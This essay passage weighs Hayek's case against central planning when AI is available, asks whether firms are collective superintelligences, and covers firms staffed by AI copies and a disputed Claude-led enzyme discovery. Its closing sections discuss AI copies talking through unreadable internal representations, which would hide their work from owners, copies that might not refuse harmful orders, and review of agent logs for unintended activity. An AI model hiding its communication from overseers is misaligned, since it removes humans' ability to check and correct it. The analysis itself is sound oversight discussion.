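In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek argued that competition produces knowledge that nobody had before. We hold a race because we don't know who will win. Similarly, companies compete partly because nobody knows in advance which goods people will want, how scarce those goods are or who can make them most cheaply. A planner therefore couldn't learn these things even by collecting everything that people already know.

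Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone asks you out of the blue what you would pay for a can of sparkling water, you probably can't say. You find out when you reach a café after walking five miles on a hot day. Davidson accepts that a model with past sales and a weather forecast could predict the demand for cold drinks quite well, so the example isn't a very strong argument against using a central AI. It works better for a product no one has tried, because there are no past sales to learn from.

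Davidson also argues that AI can't act as an entrepreneur because it learns only from the past, citing a 2023 finding that language models don't generalize beyond their training data. That finding no longer holds for newer models, and human entrepreneurs also learn only from the past. An AI could propose a new product, but it would still have to make some units and see whether people bought them.

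A central AI could run such trials itself, perhaps more cheaply than competing firms, which duplicate each other's work and often go bankrupt. Hayek admitted that competition is a costly way to discover things, and that nobody can measure how well it works in the cases that matter, since that would require knowing what there was to find. His evidence was that societies that use competition have discovered more than others.

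His strongest argument is about who gets to run the trials. In a market, someone who thinks they know a cheaper method can risk their own money, undercut everyone else and be proved right. If an authority sets the prices, they have to convince the authority first. Suppose that anyone judging a certain good but odd idea has a 20 percent chance of seeing its merit. With one planner, the inventor has a 20 percent chance of getting to try it. With ten investors who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

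1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Ten copies of one AI model, like Waymo's cars, would tend to make the same mistakes, so asking all ten wouldn't help much. A planner could use different models and give each its own budget, which would bring back a good deal of competition, although the state would still own everything.

A central AI might also reduce how much people learn for themselves. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people whose efforts to solve their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them good advice, they make less effort, and the shared stock of knowledge can shrink. This is a theoretical result, and it might not hold if AI systems did enough research to make up for the loss. Otherwise, a planner that relied on people's discoveries could have less knowledge to draw on.

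### Firms that already plan

Supporters of planning can point out that large companies already do a lot of it. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to schedule when each store should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. A founder said that a store manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Some multinational companies are larger than some national economies, and they don't use an internal market to set a price each time one department hands something to another.

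Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a mathematical model to show how AI could extend this kind of planning. A firm has N local managers, and its headquarters can process information about K of their sites. Suppose that central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and that a manager working alone could get a share α of the uncoordinated value. If knowledge can move freely to headquarters, central ownership is sure to produce more when

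λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if headquarters can track only 20 cafés, coordination has to make effort about six times as valuable before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, coordination only has to make effort 1.2 times as valuable. This result depends on the model's unproven assumption that local knowledge is transferable.

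They also cite evidence that economic activity is already concentrating. The four largest firms' share of American retailing grew from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This fits their account, but most of the growth came before modern AI, and mergers could explain some of it. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, thinks AI could have the opposite effect. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters. If AI gives a café owner that knowledge, the owner may no longer need the franchise. He also doubts that a model of firms can support sweeping conclusions about socialism.

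Defenders of Hayek have a good answer to the example of large companies. Davidson takes it from the economist Murray Rothbard, who argued that a firm can plan internally only because there are markets around it. Mrs. Fields can look up what flour costs and what other bakeries charge, and if its plan is bad, it loses money and customers. A planner that owned every mill and bakery would have neither check. Rothbard concluded that no firm could grow to cover the whole economy without losing the ability to calculate.

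Davidson's own example is less convincing. General Motors learned during a 1924 downturn that it had no reliable figures on how many of its cars dealers were selling. He takes this as proof that internal planning needs knowledge from the market. But the company fixed the problem by making dealers report to headquarters and buying data on car registrations, which is what a supporter of central planning would have recommended.

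Rothbard's argument rules out a single owner of everything much more clearly than it rules out an economy of a few dozen giant firms. A reader commented on the Cosmos Institute blog that the general case against planning likewise leaves room for an economy far more centralized than today's. AI seems likely to let larger firms plan well, because it helps most with computing and with passing facts along. But when a buyer merges with its supplier, other firms lose a price they could have used to check their own plans.

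## Whether an organization that knows more than its members is a collective superintelligence

Even without AI, large firms already do intellectual work far beyond the ability of any single employee. Some writers conclude that companies are already superintelligent beings. Others disagree, partly because they use a different test for superintelligence.

### Bostrom's definition and a weaker test

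The philosopher Nick Bostrom described collective superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his definition as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

Bostrom's definition requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform every current cognitive system, including today's organizations. No existing firm can qualify, however much it knows, because a firm such as the chip maker TSMC would have to vastly outperform itself. Bostrom intentionally used the abilities of the early twenty-first century as the baseline, and he allowed that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Ice Age.

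Critics find it odd that Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligent mind to be far better than people at nearly everything, but a superintelligent group to be far better than existing groups. If something important happens once an AI reaches a certain level of ability, one would expect it to happen at the same level for an organization, and a standard that changes with the date can't be used to judge whether any organization has reached that level. In Bostrom's defense, his main concern was whether something new could overpower everyone alive at the time, and the strongest existing groups are the right comparison for that purpose. But his definition is then of little use for assessing what firms can already do.

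A weaker test is whether an organization can do intellectual work that no single human could. A chip maker passes easily, since nobody could learn every step of its process. But almost any firm with enough specialists also passes, so passing is little evidence of how intelligent a firm is.

### The case for calling firms intelligent

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that large corporations are intelligent agents. He uses a standard textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. He adds that corporations have goals, make plans, and reason through their business processes. Some of a corporation's knowledge is in databases and memos, but he thinks most of it is in the minds and skills of its members, including their sense of how things are done there. He takes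 Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 as proof that a company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member.

This shows only that no one person controlled Apple. Kuipers doesn't claim that Apple was smarter than Jobs. He thinks corporations lack imagination and that individual designers far surpass them.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* makes a similar case and counts a firm's computers as part of the firm. It also reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran an AI safety institute at the time, that organizations are less versatile than people. A company that designs excellent engines probably can't write a good novel, while an ordinary engineer can at least attempt one.

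### Airliners and board games

An article by AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, concludes that corporations are superintelligent "only in a limited sense". They can do far more than one person on tasks that split into many pieces a person can handle, such as designing every part of a smartphone. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

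Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, makes much the same distinction in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than choose its strongest player, and would still have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team drawn from the whole world.

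A simple calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose a design has ten parts, and each of ten engineers has a 99 percent chance of getting their own specialty right but only a 50 percent chance with each of the others. An engineer working alone gets the whole design right with a probability of

0.99 × 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002

If each engineer does the part they know best, the probability is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

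Choosing a move in Go requires considering the whole board, so a group can't divide the work among its members and plays about as well as its best player. The calculation also assumes that fitting the ten parts together takes no time or effort. In shipyards and aircraft plants, people can take a long time to learn how to fit their work together.

### Knowledge the firm cannot call up

A person who knows two related facts may eventually connect them. In a firm, those facts may be known by two people who never meet, like the developer who knew about the 72-hour delay and the manager who knew which users it might harm. A firm of 10,000 people who each know one useful fact has about 50 million pairs of facts. If everyone talks regularly with 50 colleagues, those conversations cover only 0.5% of the pairs. *The UFAI among us* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") argues that corporations are good at passing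 information down a hierarchy, poor at passing it up, and even worse at "adding up small correlations".

Even knowledge that reaches the right office may go unused, as when the American nuclear weapons agency ignored its own written warning before trying to make Fogbank again.

Yudkowsky proposes two stricter tests, defined in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to you, if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a better strategy for its goals than the one it is following. He argues that corporations fail both tests. A few firms have improved their forecasts by letting staff bet on future events, but nobody knows how to pool people's strategic judgment in a similar way. Employees can often see a better strategy than their company's, and he thinks companies are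 usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

These tests show that firms fall well short of superintelligence, but people fail them too, since most of us have friends who could suggest a better way to reach our goals.

Other objections concern whether the knowledge serves an aim. The supply chain behind a pencil draws on more knowledge than any firm has, but it has no aims. The logger wants wages, and may not know that the wood will be used for pencils. If producing something that no participant could make alone were enough, this market would count as a superintelligence, which makes the term too broad. Firms are better candidates because they have budgets and plans, though their members don't always pursue the same ends. For example, an executive may turn down a scheme that would profit the firm for fear of going to prison.

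A firm can also have a lot of stored skill without being good at new problems. Intel's factories could make chips by copying a process that nobody fully understood, which takes little intelligence as long as nothing changes. Its engineers needed more intelligence to track down a new fault. An organization that knows more than its members is therefore better than any of them at problems it can divide up, but it may be worse than some of them at other problems.

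### Firms staffed by copies of one AI

These limits exist partly because the members are human. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company in which AI systems do every job, including management, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025). Google could have a million copies of its best engineers, he writes, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". It could also copy a whole team that works well together. If the team's members have adjusted to each other, and those adjustments are stored in their weights and records, copying all of them would preserve the adjustments, which a shipyard loses when it hires people one at a time.

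Copies share weights, as robots in a fleet do, so training makes all of them equally skilled. This matters for the weaker test because ten engineers outperform one by knowing different things, an advantage ten identical copies lack. The copies finish sooner, but one copy with enough time and a way to keep notes could do whatever the group could. A comment on the AISafety.info article similarly distinguishes "parallel" superintelligence, which just has more of the same intelligence, from "collective" superintelligence, which also requires organization.

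The copies stop being identical as soon as they start work, because each has its own context. A copy that has spent all day with one customer knows what that customer wants, and the others don't.

| | Staff of people | Staff of AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Skill from training | Varies from person to person | The same in every copy |
| Facts from today's work | Known to whoever was there | In one copy's context |
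| Passing on a skill | Months or years of practice | Retrain once, then copy the weights |
| Passing on a fact | Tell a colleague | Write it where other copies will read it |

A firm of copies would therefore have much less trouble with tacit skill than with Hayek's knowledge of time and place, which would still be dispersed among its members.

Patel describes a central AI he calls mega-Sundar, after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It would keep sending out specialized copies and absorbing what they had learned by using written summaries, exchanging the models' internal representations or editing the weights directly. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

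That seems too optimistic, at least for summaries. Suppose 10,000 copies each read and write a million tokens (word fragments) a day, and the central AI can take in a million tokens at a time. Each copy gets 100 tokens, or about 75 words, to report its day. The central AI could request more, but it would have to identify what was missing, and a copy might leave out a detail that only another department would recognize as important, as human experts do in their reports. Several central AIs could take in longer reports, but each would then have a different context. Training on everything the copies have seen avoids the limit on report length but takes longer, and a fact that came up only once may leave little trace in the weights.

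Readers of the essay pointed to the cost of computing. On a fixed budget, two copies each get half the tokens that one would, and they must spend some of them on communicating. A mistake could also spread to every copy at once, as with Waymo's cars. Patel is only 25 percent sure that his account is roughly right, and it concerns future systems that can do basically anything a person can.

### The search by 950 Claude agents

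Companies have started to use large groups of copies of an AI model for research. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that its agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that the claim soon caused a dispute. The agents studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026), they collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of the 20, whose function is still unknown, combined an enzyme with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, a layout similar to part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

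Ordinary software sorts sequences by features someone chose in advance, so it misses oddities nobody thought to list. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude found the system by looking directly at the DNA and recognizing the repeats. Recognizing such repeats had taken a biologist's trained eye, and no biologist has time to look through billions of sequences.

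The search took 949 sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). That is about 227,000 tokens per session, roughly the length of two novels, so each agent handled only a small part of the search. Their findings reached the human reviewers as written reports. But a single agent could presumably have done the same search in at most about two years and four months, even if every session had lasted the full 21.5 hours. The group's main advantage was therefore speed, which makes the search a much better example of parallel work than of a group that knows more than its members.

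Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published this, but had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre calls Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He initially raised the concern that his team's information had gone into training later models. He has since said that he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and that he finds it more plausible that the search relied more on human direction and earlier knowledge than the company suggests.

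Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company also says it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists can't read them. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the technical report, the agents ran the first phase without human intervention, while people directed the later analysis. A biologist told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" well "when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

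If Anthropic's account of its training is correct, copies of Claude in Copenhagen had the team's work in their contexts, but the copies doing the search did not and had to find the pattern without it. (The two groups may also have used different versions.) This separation was deliberate, since scientists would be less willing to share unpublished work with an AI that passed it on. If Mestre is right about human direction, some of the knowledge came from Anthropic's own biologists, perhaps through their choice of which enzymes to search. The public evidence doesn't settle this. A third biologist told the *New York Times*, "Many of us know about these systems," which suggests that researchers in the field knew more than they had published.

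### Hanson's argument that useful knowledge is spread out

If a firm of copies could learn everything it needed by itself, it might outpace all other firms. The economist Robin Hanson argued against this possibility in a 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in an AI's ability.) Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which different parties make and then sell to or copy from each other. In his view, no single project has more than a small share of this knowledge, so a project that cut itself off would fall behind. He admired Cyc, the attempt to write down common sense by hand, because its builders took seriously how much an AI would have to know. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve its own way of thinking could acquire the knowledge for itself, and might therefore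 need little from others.

Language models have since learned, by training on text, much of what Cyc's staff were typing in. Yudkowsky seems closer to right about method, because a better way of learning replaced an enormous amount of manual work. But millions of people wrote that text, so the knowledge still came from many parties, as Hanson would expect, though most of them never agreed to a trade.

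Hanson's argument is stronger for knowledge that its owners keep private. A firm of copies can't learn from public text how Zeiss polishes its mirrors, and would have to buy the mirrors, hire someone from Zeiss or repeat the research. Patel similarly argues that General Motors could copy an engineer as good as any of Tesla's but still wouldn't have the recordings of millions of hours of driving that Tesla uses for training. He expects AI firms to be much larger than today's firms. They may not merge into one, he argues, because a firm still needs profits and losses to show whether its plans are working.

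A firm of copies could still pass Bostrom's test. Yudkowsky lists advantages it would have over a corporation, including faster thinking, perfectly cooperative copies and the ability to improve its own algorithms. It could also make a single mind larger, which might help with problems like Go that a group can't divide up. If the copies were as capable as good human specialists in most fields, these advantages might let the firm vastly outperform today's organizations. It wouldn't need a perfect mega-Sundar to do this, because existing firms are so bad at retrieving what their members know.

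### Staff knowledge as a check on power

People who run organizations today need the cooperation of those who know how the work is done. In the bargaining model of Cullen and colleagues, a worker's pay falls as an AI system gets better at doing the job alone. The worker's power to object to anything the firm does also falls, because the firm loses less if the worker refuses to cooperate.

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that tobacco companies have acted with great disregard for other people's lives, but they consist of humans who would balk at some things, such as a plan that would kill everyone including themselves. Laws also work partly by threatening individual managers with punishment. Copies of an AI might have no comparable personal interests, so whether they refused an order would depend on their training.

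Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this argument to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, who could lose control even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. Unwritten knowledge is only one reason institutions need people, but an important one, because an employer can't simply confiscate it.

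Still, the check has often been weak, and tobacco companies found enough willing staff for decades. It also doesn't reliably benefit the public. Lockheed's machinists used their position to keep job rules that made planes more expensive, and a factory manager who hides spare capacity from a planner uses private knowledge the same way. The check is probably strongest against orders that nearly everyone would refuse, which are also the ones where losing it would matter most.

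People might also lose their skills once a central AI does the work. At the rate Benkard estimated for the TriStar plant, five years without production would leave only 9 percent of the stock of experience (0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 0.09). Other estimates of forgetting are much lower, and the customer-support agents kept most of their improvement when their AI tool went offline. But those agents were still answering customers themselves. People who only approve an AI's answers get less practice, and would find it harder to resume the work or notice a wrong answer. The weapons laboratories became too confident in their calculations during a pause of just three years.

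### Whether central records would make oversight easier

Dispersed and unwritten knowledge also protects organizations from outside scrutiny. A regulator can't search employees' heads, and experts may answer truthfully but leave things out, as the laser builders did. If an AI system did the work and kept readable records, an inspector could see what it had read and written at each step. In the Claude search, Yoon and colleagues used the session transcripts to see how an agent had noticed the repeats, and linked this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Nobody can check in this way how a human biologist first noticed the repeats.

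But an inspector also needs access to the records and enough time to read them. Outsiders can't yet compare the Copenhagen team's unpublished work with Anthropic's, as Recul points out, so the records haven't ended the dispute over credit. Reading records can also be expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of them for unintended activity by its agents, according to Bot Mutiny. Other AI systems could do much of the reading, though a copy of the system under review might miss the same things.

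Readable records also depend on how the copies communicate. Patel expects them to exchange internal representations directly, which would be fast but leave nothing a person could read. In a footnote he considers making them communicate in tokens instead, because compressing a thought can improve it, though he adds that the tokens needn't resemble human language. Unless the copies had to use ordinary language, Patel's shareholders would know "roughly nothing" about a company whose AI managers knew everything. Requiring ordinary language would slow communication somewhat, but the owners could follow what the copies told each other.
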